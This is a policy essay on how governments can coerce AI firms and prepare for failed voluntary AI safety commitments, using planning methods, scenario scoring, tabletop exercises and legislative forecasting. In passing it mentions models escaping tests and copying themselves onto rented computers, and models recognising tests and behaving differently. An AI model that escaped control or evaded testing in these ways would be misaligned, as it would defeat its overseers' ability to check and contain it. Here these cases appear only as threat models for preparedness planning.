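A government can use nearly any of its powers to coerce an AI company into either adding a safeguard or removing one. One way to tell which it is doing is to look at what the company must do to end the pressure. The government is enforcing safety if the company has to run a test, install a safeguard or hold back a model, and removing a safeguard if the company has to give up a limit.

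| Power | Use that adds a safeguard | Use that removes one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing | Buy only from companies that pass an outside audit (hypothetical) | Buy only from companies that accept any lawful use (Hegseth's policy since January 2026) |
| Supply chain designation | Exclude a company whose models keep escaping their test environments (hypothetical) | Exclude a company that limits military use (March 2026) |
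| Defense Production Act | Demand safety test results (Biden, 2023) | Demand a model without usage limits (Hegseth's threat, February 2026) |
| Export controls | Stop foreign access until a company secures its model weights (hypothetical) | Give licences only to companies that drop their limits (hypothetical) |

The test doesn't settle every case, because the department also presented its demand as a matter of safety. It feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to work during an operation. That is a reasonable fear about any supplier of military software, whatever one thinks of how Hegseth acted on it.

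The ruling on section 4713 makes both uses easier. If a Secretary may exclude a company because its model might not do what the military wants, he can probably also exclude one whose model has broken out of a test. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) examines how far this reasoning extends. A cloud provider that says it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay might also count as a supply chain risk, and so might a company that merely criticises the government.

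NSPM-11, a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system used for national security without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the military from a supplier that withdraws its product during a mission, but it also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous flaw would need permission before switching the system off. Civilian proposals for shutdown orders assume that the company can stop its model quickly, so a plan that relies on such orders should name an official who can give this approval at any hour.

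### What companies can do in return

The government's dependence on Claude was Anthropic's main source of leverage. Hegseth told Amodei that the model had "exquisite capabilities", and his own order kept Claude in service for up to six months. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. The National Security Agency continued to use an early version of Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Fudan University notes that NSPM-11 directs agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers where national security requires the companies' help.

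A government's threat to cut off a supplier is believable only if the government can manage without that supplier. Suppose a government values holding a company to its promise at 5, but would lose 8 by giving up the company's product because no substitute is ready. The company can ignore the threat. If a second supplier reduces that loss to 3, the company has to take the threat seriously, and the government may never need to carry it out. A government might therefore diversify its suppliers first. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to bring in models from several companies, and in May the department announced agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI and SpaceX. Switching takes time, though. The department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so a government needs to start looking for a substitute before a crisis.

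Diversification also weakens safety. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A government with more suppliers can more easily pick the one with the fewest limits, and each company knows this when it decides which limits to keep. A government that wants several suppliers and good safeguards has to set the same minimum safeguards for all of them.

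The largest American developers would have limited leverage from threatening to relocate, because they depend on American data centres, staff and investors, and the government could use export controls to stop them from taking their model weights abroad. Withdrawing a product from a smaller market is more plausible. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he took this back within days. Britain would find such a threat harder to dismiss because its market is smaller than the EU's.

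Companies can also try to change who makes the rules. In 2025, technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a network of political funds called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from trade associations, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The employees of rival companies had an obvious reason to help, since the department could do the same to their employers.

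### Coercion between states

Lutnick's letter cut off foreign governments along with everyone else outside the United States. Any country that runs public services on American models could be cut off in the same way, even if it is an ally and has no quarrel with the company. It needs a substitute ready for the same reason the Pentagon does.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a more dangerous kind of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on the training run, then bomb the data centres if those attacks failed. If every state expects this, none should attempt such a project. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,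 and think it already describes the great powers' position.

Critics doubt that the comparison holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed how much AI progress would justify sabotage, and a state may not be able to see how far its rival has got. Developers could also spread training across many sites or protect it underground. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, whereas bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A state that expected an attack would also have reason to hurry and to hide its work. This last objection applies most directly to failed safety promises, since a foreign government could see a company racing ahead in secret as part of a national bid for dominance.

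### Do threats make promises more believable?

The argument for preparing to coerce AI companies is that a promise means little if breaking it has no consequences. A government that has a substitute supplier, a drafted order and an official authorized to sign it may rarely need to use them, because companies know it has them. American nuclear utilities took the industry's own inspectors seriously partly because a federal regulator could close a plant.

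A threat only works if the company can avoid the penalty by keeping its promise. The department's threat against Anthropic may not have met this condition. In California, the department argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and the judge took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing. If so, the threat gave Anthropic no reason to agree. In the appeals court's account, Anthropic was designated because it refused to sign, so the threat could at least have worked.

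One objection to coercion is that it punishes companies for what they reveal. Suppose a company finds a dangerous capability in a new model, and reporting it will lead the government to delay the release by four weeks, costing the company $154 million in profit. If the company says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that the government will find out, impose the same delay and add a fine. The expected cost of silence is 20 per cent of the lost profit plus the fine, so the company does better by reporting only if the fine is above $616 million. If the government promises a delay of only two weeks to companies that come forward, any fine above $231 million is enough. A shorter delay for companies that report can therefore encourage reporting as much as a much larger fine would.

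The Anthropic dispute gives some support to the worry about disclosure. Anthropic had told the department plainly what Claude could not do reliably, and in his memo Michael treated the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a think tank close to Trump later backed the department by citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI. Employees of several AI companies told the California court that such measures would discourage professional debate about the risks. None of this proves that any company has hidden a test result, and Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos within weeks of its designation. But successful concealment leaves no public trace, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring.

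American aviation partly solved this problem in the 1970s. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots have reported. A similar system for AI would send dangerous test results to an office that neither buys models nor imposes penalties. The defence department already had a modest rule of this kind, which assigned supply chain risk assessments to its intelligence chief. But in Anthropic's case, Michael wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating the contract.

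## How can planners prepare for failures they cannot predict?

Governments usually prepare for disasters by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then spending the most on those that rank highest. This works well for floods and house fires, which happen often enough for officials to estimate the odds, but badly for failures of AI safety commitments. Companies have been making these commitments for only about three years, and the catastrophes that worry governments most haven't happened. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. Instead of ranking dangers, planners can look for preparations that would help in many possible futures, and for early signs of which future is arriving.

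### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British risk assessments ranked pandemic flu as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. When a new health secretary took office in 2018, officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was about 3 per cent in any year and that a "reasonable worst case" would kill 750,000 people. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. The only other scenario for human infectious disease covered new infections other than flu, and the 2019 assessment assumed that such an outbreak would kill 200 people. Even if one had been certain to happen every year, it would have caused less than a hundredth of the deaths expected from flu. Covid-19 was such an infection, and more than 200,000 people in the UK have died with it on their death certificates.

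*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Hallett argues that officials mistakenly let one scenario, flu, stand for every pandemic, though she doesn't think they were wrong to put flu first and writes that it is still the greatest risk of its type. Officials planned to cope with the illness and deaths that flu would cause, which they treated as inevitable, and gave little thought to stopping a disease from spreading. As a result, the UK had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

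A review of the 2009 swine flu outbreak warned that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single scenarios and assess a wider range, according to its *About this module*.

A government could easily make the same mistake with AI promises by preparing only for a company that openly breaks its word. A plan that began with "when we discover a breach" would not have helped when Google publicly dropped its pledge on weapons or when Anthropic's models got out of the company's safety tests.

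AI also fits poorly into the current British system. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The public risk register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, so it includes no sudden AI emergency to plan for.

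### Testing the assumptions behind a plan

RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army at the end of the Cold War, when the enemy in most of the Army's plans was disappearing. It starts from a plan that already exists and looks for the places where it could break. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the work into five steps:

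1. List the assumptions in the plan, including those nobody has written down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers.
3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening.
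4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Shaping and hedging actions are easy to confuse. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains them with a plan to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow hers on Friday is a hedging action.

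Suppose a country has no AI law and relies on companies to give its testing institute each new model a month before release. The table applies the method to this plan.

| Load-bearing assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hand over their models on time | A rival's launch makes a company hurry | Two handovers in a row are more than a week late | Set up secure testing rooms in the companies' offices | Train staff to test models after release, without the company's help |
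| A month is long enough to find dangerous abilities | New models recognise tests and behave differently | Users find an ability that the institute missed | Pay for research into better tests | Agree with hospitals and power companies how to warn them |
| A company waits if the results are bad | Investors or customers press for the release | A company launches before answering the institute's objections | Make waiting a condition of government contracts | Draft an emergency law |
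| The institute will still have a building next year | Nothing plausible | None needed | None needed | None needed |

Officials only have to agree that each of these failures could happen, which is usually much easier than agreeing on how likely it is.

Imagining what could happen is harder, because people tend to project current trends forward. To counter this, Dewar and colleagues asked RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep and had to work out what the Army was now for. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The researchers then matched the changes suggested by these questions to the assumptions they had already listed. For example, they had listed the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in global stability, and a question about whether the United States was still the world's policeman suggested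 one way this could prove false. Someone planning for AI might ask whether the most capable models still come from companies that have signed any voluntary safety commitments.

### Which signs to watch and when to act

A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues expect ambiguity to be a bigger problem than fakery. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations took over peacekeeping from the United States. No single UN mission could have shown that this was happening, so planners had to decide in advance how many missions would be enough. One late handover of a model to a testing institute is also ambiguous, so the table requires two. A company's statement that it "remains committed to safety" is a poor signpost because the company can say this whether or not it keeps its commitments. The date the institute received the model is better evidence.

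Planners cannot take every shaping and hedging action at once, so the method includes a test for which ones to start now. An action can wait only if a warning that the assumption is failing will come early enough to complete it, or if there will be no warning but the action would still do some good after the failure. In the invented example, the institute might learn two weeks before a launch that a company will not hand over its model. Drafting a public warning takes two days, so it can wait, but training staff to test models from outside takes six months, so it has to begin while the companies are still cooperating.

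The oil company Shell is the standard success story for scenario planning. In the early 1980s it was considering an enormous gas platform in the North Sea, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. An informal European limit of 35 per cent on the Soviet share of the market helped keep prices high. Shell's planners imagined a Soviet Union that reformed and won the right to sell more gas, and they named several politicians who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price collapsed, it bought reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. This account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, and companies rarely publish the scenarios that led them to waste money.

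Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that the method works. They write that no single plan can prove that it does, because nobody runs a rival plan alongside for comparison. They rely on whether planners find the method useful, which is a weak test. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out, and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done much to prepare.

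Dewar and colleagues' method examines assumptions one at a time to keep the work manageable. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 different combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), too many for any planning team to study. This limitation matters especially for AI promises, because their failures are likely to come together. AI companies watch each other, and in an assurance game, a company that sees a rival drop a promise has a good reason to drop its own. Hallett found a similar flaw in Britain's pandemic planning, which took too little account of how one part of an emergency can set off another. Dewar and colleagues would allow an exception for a combination that clearly has special effects, and several companies abandoning the same promise within a few weeks seems to qualify.

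A hedge against an assumption's failure can also make that failure more likely. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, when backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack that standing your ground might have prevented. A government that publicly prepares for companies to break their promises might persuade each company that the others are about to do so. Hedges that also deter companies from breaking their promises, such as a drafted law or a substitute supplier, still need to be public, but the rest are better made quietly.

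### What would a government need to be able to do?

Assumption-based planning needs a reasonably complete plan. When RAND applied the method to an Army wish list that ignored costs, the exercise produced little of use, because the Army had not yet made the hard choices that reveal what planners are assuming. Many governments are at an even earlier stage with AI. Capability-based planning suits them better, because planners start with a set of possible crises and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each.

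The United States used this approach after the attacks of September 2001. Officials wrote 15 national planning scenarios and derived a long list of capabilities from them, such as treating mass casualties. Twelve of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues, who adapted the method to AI in August 2026, tried to avoid this bias by choosing their scenarios systematically.

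The researchers considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each they chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes. The questions for cyberattacks are whether anyone intended the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without a human approving the crucial step. Three questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as unintended, concentrated and autonomous. The opposite combination would be many criminals using a widely available model and approving each attack themselves. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers chose the most severe. Eight scenarios for each of four crises would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place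 and 29 in another, so some combinations presumably had no scenario.

The capabilities are pairs of a function and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means being able to cut off a model that is already in use. There are 65 of them. A rater judges each capability in each scenario as follows:

- Applicable (A) is 1 if the scenario creates a need for the capability, and 0 otherwise.
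- Deployable (D) is 1 if a competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
- Necessary (N) is 1 if the response would fail without it and nothing else could take its place.
- Effectiveness (E) runs from 1, for no noticeable difference, to 3, for changing the course of the crisis.
- Externalities (X) measure the harm done by using the capability. They run from 1, where it costs only money and effort, to 3, where the harm lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

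Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national disaster, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence.

### A worked example of the no-regret count

A no-regret capability is one that helps in many futures without doing serious harm in them. For each capability c, the count is

R(c) = |{s : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of", so R(c) is the number of scenarios s in which the capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. The table uses invented ratings for three capabilities and four scenarios. A is 1 wherever the table shows ratings.

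| Capability | Criminals use a model to shut down hospitals (S = 1) | A company hides a test result and someone builds a biological weapon (S = 2) | Thieves copy badly guarded model weights (S = 1) | A model escapes from a test and copies itself onto rented computers (S = 3) | R(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one official in charge of the response | N=0, E=2, X=1 | N=1, E=2, X=1 | N=0, E=2, X=1 | N=1, E=2, X=1 | 4 |
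| Inspect the company's models and records | N=0, E=1, X=1 | N=1, E=2, X=2 | N=0, E=2, X=1 | N=1, E=2, X=1 | 3 |
| Shut down data centres | N=0, E=2, X=3 | not applicable | N=0, E=1, X=3 | N=1, E=3, X=2 | 1 |

Inspection scores 3 because it does too little to help the hospitals. Shutting down data centres would slow the criminals, but it would also cut off many people who were in no danger, so that case doesn't count. Inspection passes only in the last scenario, where it is the only capability that changes the course of the crisis.

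A government with different priorities can apply another rule to the same ratings. If it wants insurance against the worst cases, it counts the scenarios where N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2. The official in charge and the inspections then score 2 each, and the shutdown scores 1. If it cares only about decisive action, it requires E = 3 and X ≤ 2. The shutdown then scores 1 and the others score 0.

None of these rules uses a probability, but the choice of scenarios affects the result in much the same way. If the planners added three more versions of the escaped model with the same ratings, the share of scenarios in which the shutdown passes would rise from one in four (25 per cent) to four in seven (57 per cent), although nothing in the world had changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that it is better to declare the bias by fixing the axes first. A finance ministry would also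 still have to compare costs, because a telephone list and a billion-dollar laboratory can both have an X of 1.

### What the pilot found

The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They say they treat the results as tentative. The pilot's most striking result is their judgement that a competent government usually could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could do some of the work.

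Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could start coordinating before it decides how much risk it will accept. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking that officials already have working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps take few resources. However, under the rule that counts only decisive action, mobilising institutions passed in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model ranked first with 32 per cent.

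Coordination's lead probably comes partly from the method, which counts the scenarios where a capability helps without doing harm. Almost any crisis calls for coordination, and it nearly always helps a little and rarely hurts anyone. Another result in the same pilot makes the ranking harder to use. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. In a scenario that needed 12, a government with 11 would look well prepared on a list but would still fail. The no-regret count misses this because it scores each capability as if it were useful alone, and raters were told to assume that whatever had to happen next would be in place. For this kind of crisis, it may be better to assemble one complete response than to acquire the most widely useful parts of several.

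The researchers list other limits. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 pairs, so experts' time is the bottleneck. They tried using language models as raters, but say the models' ratings would need checking against expert judgement first. If no state has taken an action before, a rating of its effectiveness is an informed guess. The method shows what a government should be able to do, but not what any particular government can already do. It also doesn't show when to act, though the signposts of assumption-based planning could help with that.

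Britain could use the results fairly soon because it already has a National Capabilities Assessment, which tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. The assessment has no set of AI scenarios, and no department is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across government.

### A registry of who would do what

Even a government with every capability on the list would depend on other people's decisions. In the hypothetical case of the escaped model, the developer might plan to ask the cloud provider to cut it off. The provider might plan to wait for a government order so that its customer couldn't sue it. The responsible agency might plan to act once it had the developer's full report. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they would leave the model running while the provider waited for the order and the agency waited for the report.

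Mengesha, who also led the capability study, proposes a Scenario Response Registry to reveal such mismatches beforehand. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent panel whose members rotate. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a dated statement, in a standard format, of what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the filings and suggest changes. It could publish the scenarios but show the filings only to those who needed them.

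Companies would need a reason to take part, since preparing for a crisis costs them money while the benefits go mostly to other people. They may also prefer vague plans, which leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good filings with lighter regulation, access to publicly owned computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Companies could also back their filings with the forfeitable bonds he proposes.

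These incentives also have problems. Rewards for good filings favour companies that write well, and a bond gives a company a reason not to notice that the bond's trigger has been met. Anthropic's old policy had the same weakness. An outside inspector would help in both cases.

Mengesha accepts several other objections. Companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. A set of filings that looks complete could create false confidence. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or be influenced by companies that want a narrow list or officials who want a wide one. Rival states are unlikely to share their weaknesses, but he answers that a registry could begin within one country, or between two allies, as long as the participants used compatible procedures. He also argues that starting now with an imperfect system is better than waiting for a perfect one, since institutions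 learn by practising.

That argument is convincing about finding mismatches but less convincing about making anyone act. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also began imperfectly, and for years its members' emissions fell no faster than other companies'. A filing without a bond is another voluntary promise and can fail in the same ways as the original. But it can be useful even if it isn't kept. If the cloud provider's filing shows that the provider will wait for a government order, officials learn that they need to prepare one.

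### What have players learned from simulated AI crises?

Mengesha thinks a basic registry would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and talk through a simulated crisis as it unfolds. Three groups have run influential exercises about advanced AI.

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. They decide what research to pursue, what to keep secret and whom to make agreements with, and facilitators judge the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. The researchers report that races between the teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily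 on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a whole game. The evidence is the facilitators' experience, and some of them had also designed the game.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used about 25 tabletop exercises to help write *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story about companies automating their own AI research. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading AI company, the Chinese leadership and the AI systems themselves. The published story has two endings, one in which the race continues and humans lose control, and one in which the leading company slows down. It doesn't include a count of how many exercises ended each way, so readers can't separate what the players did from what the writers expected.

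RAND has adapted a format called "The Day After", which it developed in the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises. Players first handle a crisis in the future, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to prepare. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes exercises in which players acted as senior American national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks. They did not know at first who or what was behind the attacks, and uncontrolled AI was one possibility. Their choices depended heavily on the source of the attacks, since retaliation might deter a foreign government but would not deter a runaway program. Early access to the developer's records would therefore be especially valuable to a government facing a failed safety commitment.

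All three groups found that their players had trouble cooperating or working out what was going on, but this does not show that real leaders would. The designers choose the crisis, and often the odds as well. If the rules of a game gave every unsafe launch a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and each of 43 games had one such launch, about 21 would end in disaster. That total would reflect only the odds the designers had picked, and running the game another hundred times would measure those odds more precisely without adding any information about the real world. The players also know that nobody will die, that the game will end at a set time, and that a dramatic decision makes a better game. Estimating how real governments would respond requires separate evidence about what they have done before.

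An exercise is much better at exposing gaps, provided the people who would really be in charge take part. If one of them does not know who can order a cloud provider to cut off a customer, one game is enough to reveal this, however unlikely the scenario. The same confusion among students would reveal very little about the government.

However, planners may find a gap and still fail to close it. In February 2016, British health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They concluded that the country needed options for quarantine and a better way to track infected people's contacts. Hallett found that Britain had failed to learn enough from its exercises, and when another coronavirus arrived four years later, the country still had no contact-tracing system it could expand to a whole population.

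## How well can anyone forecast what governments will do after a failure?

Forecasters are usually right when they say that a legislature won't pass a particular law, mainly because legislatures pass so few. There is much less evidence that anyone can predict what a government will do after a shock, which is what someone planning for the failure of voluntary AI commitments most needs to know. Temporary measures might be enough if a binding law would arrive within months of a disaster, but if it would take years, officials have to manage with the powers they already hold.

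### How to make a forecast that others can check

A policy forecast starts with a question that has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives an example from economics: whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the first quarter. The rule specifies which official release decides the answer, to avoid disputes about the result.

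Questions about AI law need longer rules about what counts. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates…*, a crowd of forecasters estimated the chance of a federal law regulating AI systems or their development before 1 January 2026. The rules excluded general technology laws, research funding, committees that only study AI, and laws that merely define it. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. If the question had asked only about "an AI law", forecasters could have argued about whether this act counted.

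The forecaster next needs a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. Only about 2 per cent of the bills introduced in a recent two-year Congress became law, but most of those bills never had serious backing. A closer comparison might be the years since 2023, when Congress began to debate the dangers of frontier AI in earnest. It passed no binding safety law in 2023, 2024 or 2025. A law could still pass after three years without one, so forecasters often use a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20 per cent a year. If the count starts in 2016, the rule gives 1 ÷ 12, or about 8 per cent. A forecaster should state which comparison they chose, because that choice matters more than the arithmetic.

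The last step is to adjust the base rate for what is different this time, such as a bill with sponsors from both parties or a president who opposes it. Writing down each adjustment and the reason for it helps the forecaster see later which reasons were wrong.

### A worked probability tree

When a forecast depends on whether something else happens first, a probability tree separates the two judgements. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that Congress will pass a binding frontier safety law in the next 12 months. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in that time. She puts the chance of a law at 25 per cent if there is an incident and 5 per cent if there isn't. These figures are illustrative.

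| | Binding law | No binding law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 40% × 25% = 10% | 40% × 75% = 30% | 40% |
| No serious incident | 60% × 5% = 3% | 60% × 95% = 57% | 60% |
| Total | 13% | 87% | 100% |

She forecasts a 13 per cent chance of a law. For a planner, though, the most important number is probably the 30 per cent chance of a serious incident with no law after it, which is more than twice as high.

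The tree also helps people see where they disagree. Doubling the chance of a law after an incident, from 25 to 50 per cent, would raise the forecast to 23 per cent, while doubling the chance of a law without an incident would raise it only to 16 per cent.

"Serious incident" needs its own rule for what counts. If it means a model breaking into another company's systems, the July break-in at Hugging Face counts, and the forecaster should have raised her estimate that month from 13 to 25 per cent. If it means ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the break-in probably doesn't count, and she should have gradually lowered her estimate as the year ran out.

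### Scoring the forecast

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

If Congress passes no law, the 13 per cent forecast scores (0.13 − 0)², or about 0.017. If it does pass one, the score is (0.13 − 1)², or about 0.757. A forecaster who believes 13 per cent therefore expects a score of 0.113. She can't improve her expected score by sounding more certain. If she said 2 per cent while still believing 13, it would worsen to 0.125.

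One score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and even a long run of good scores can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose someone gives each of 100 bills a 1 per cent chance and two of them pass. His average score is about 0.02, which looks excellent, though he has no idea which bills will pass. Someone who gave those two bills 50 per cent and the rest 1 per cent would score 0.005. So a forecaster of legislation should have to beat the base rate, which is much harder than beating a coin flip. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* adds that a forecaster can score well and still be overconfident, which matters to a government that weighs a forecast probability against the cost of preparing.

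### How accurate are political forecasts?

Elections provide the most evidence. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 per cent. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares markets with three poll-based models on the 2024 US elections, using a score for which lower is better. The models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about what a constant forecast of 50 per cent would score, and the market-based forecasts scored between 0.166 and 0.185. But Trump won all seven swing states, and states tend to move together, so the markets' better result is closer to one success than to seven. In a separate comparison of 24 House districts over six days, a poll-based model beat the market Kalshi in 20 of them.

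Markets also seem to underestimate the chance of upsets. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined Kalshi's prices on the day before 645 primary contests in 2026 and found that underdogs in competitive races won roughly 30 per cent more often than the prices implied. At that rate, candidates priced at 20 per cent would win about 26 per cent of the time. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) cautions that this is a single analysis by an advocacy organisation.

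Forecasting tournaments compare people on the same questions. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran one with hundreds of questions about world politics and economics. The team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won, partly by picking out the most accurate volunteers, many of whom stayed accurate in later years. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also found that past accuracy was the best guide to whose forecasts to use, ahead of how well people explained their reasoning. A government that wants good policy forecasts should therefore track how accurate its forecasters are, and be wary of eloquent advisers who don't track their own accuracy.

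Language models may make such forecasts cheaper. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. Earlier studies, which used different questions, reported comparison scores of 0.149 and 0.121. All the models in the 2025 paper did better on politics than on economics.

There is much less evidence about how well people forecast legislation. The final crowd forecast at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 1 per cent chance that a federal AI law would pass by the end of 2025, and none did. Anyone who knew how rarely Congress regulates technology could have matched that almost perfect score.

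*Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 30 May 2026, traders on the market Polymarket gave a federal AI safety law a 13 per cent chance of passing by the end of the year. The market had attracted only about $99,000 in trades since the previous November, so a few people could have moved the price. Octagon AI, which analyses such markets, quoted an undated price of 26 per cent for "AI regulation" by almost the same deadline, and said this showed that traders expected a law. In fact, that price means traders thought a law was unlikely, with about a one in four chance of passing.

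Forecasts for the same bill can also look contradictory because they concern different stages. In September 2026, traders were betting on the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill that had already passed the House. *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder* (Frances, 2026) reports a 53 per cent chance that more than 50 senators would vote for it and a 32 per cent chance that more than 60 would. Anyone who read only the first figure would have thought the bill likely to pass, but a social media post that Frances quotes put the odds of it becoming law that year at 20 per cent.

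### What do the experts' percentages mean?

Percentages from expert surveys are easy to mistake for policy forecasts. In one example, from the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts predicted that 23 per cent of their panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, then corrected its report after readers objected.

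A larger survey covers governance failure directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, including governance failure, which the study defines as rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI and so leave its risks unmanaged. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 155 claimed expertise in governance failure.

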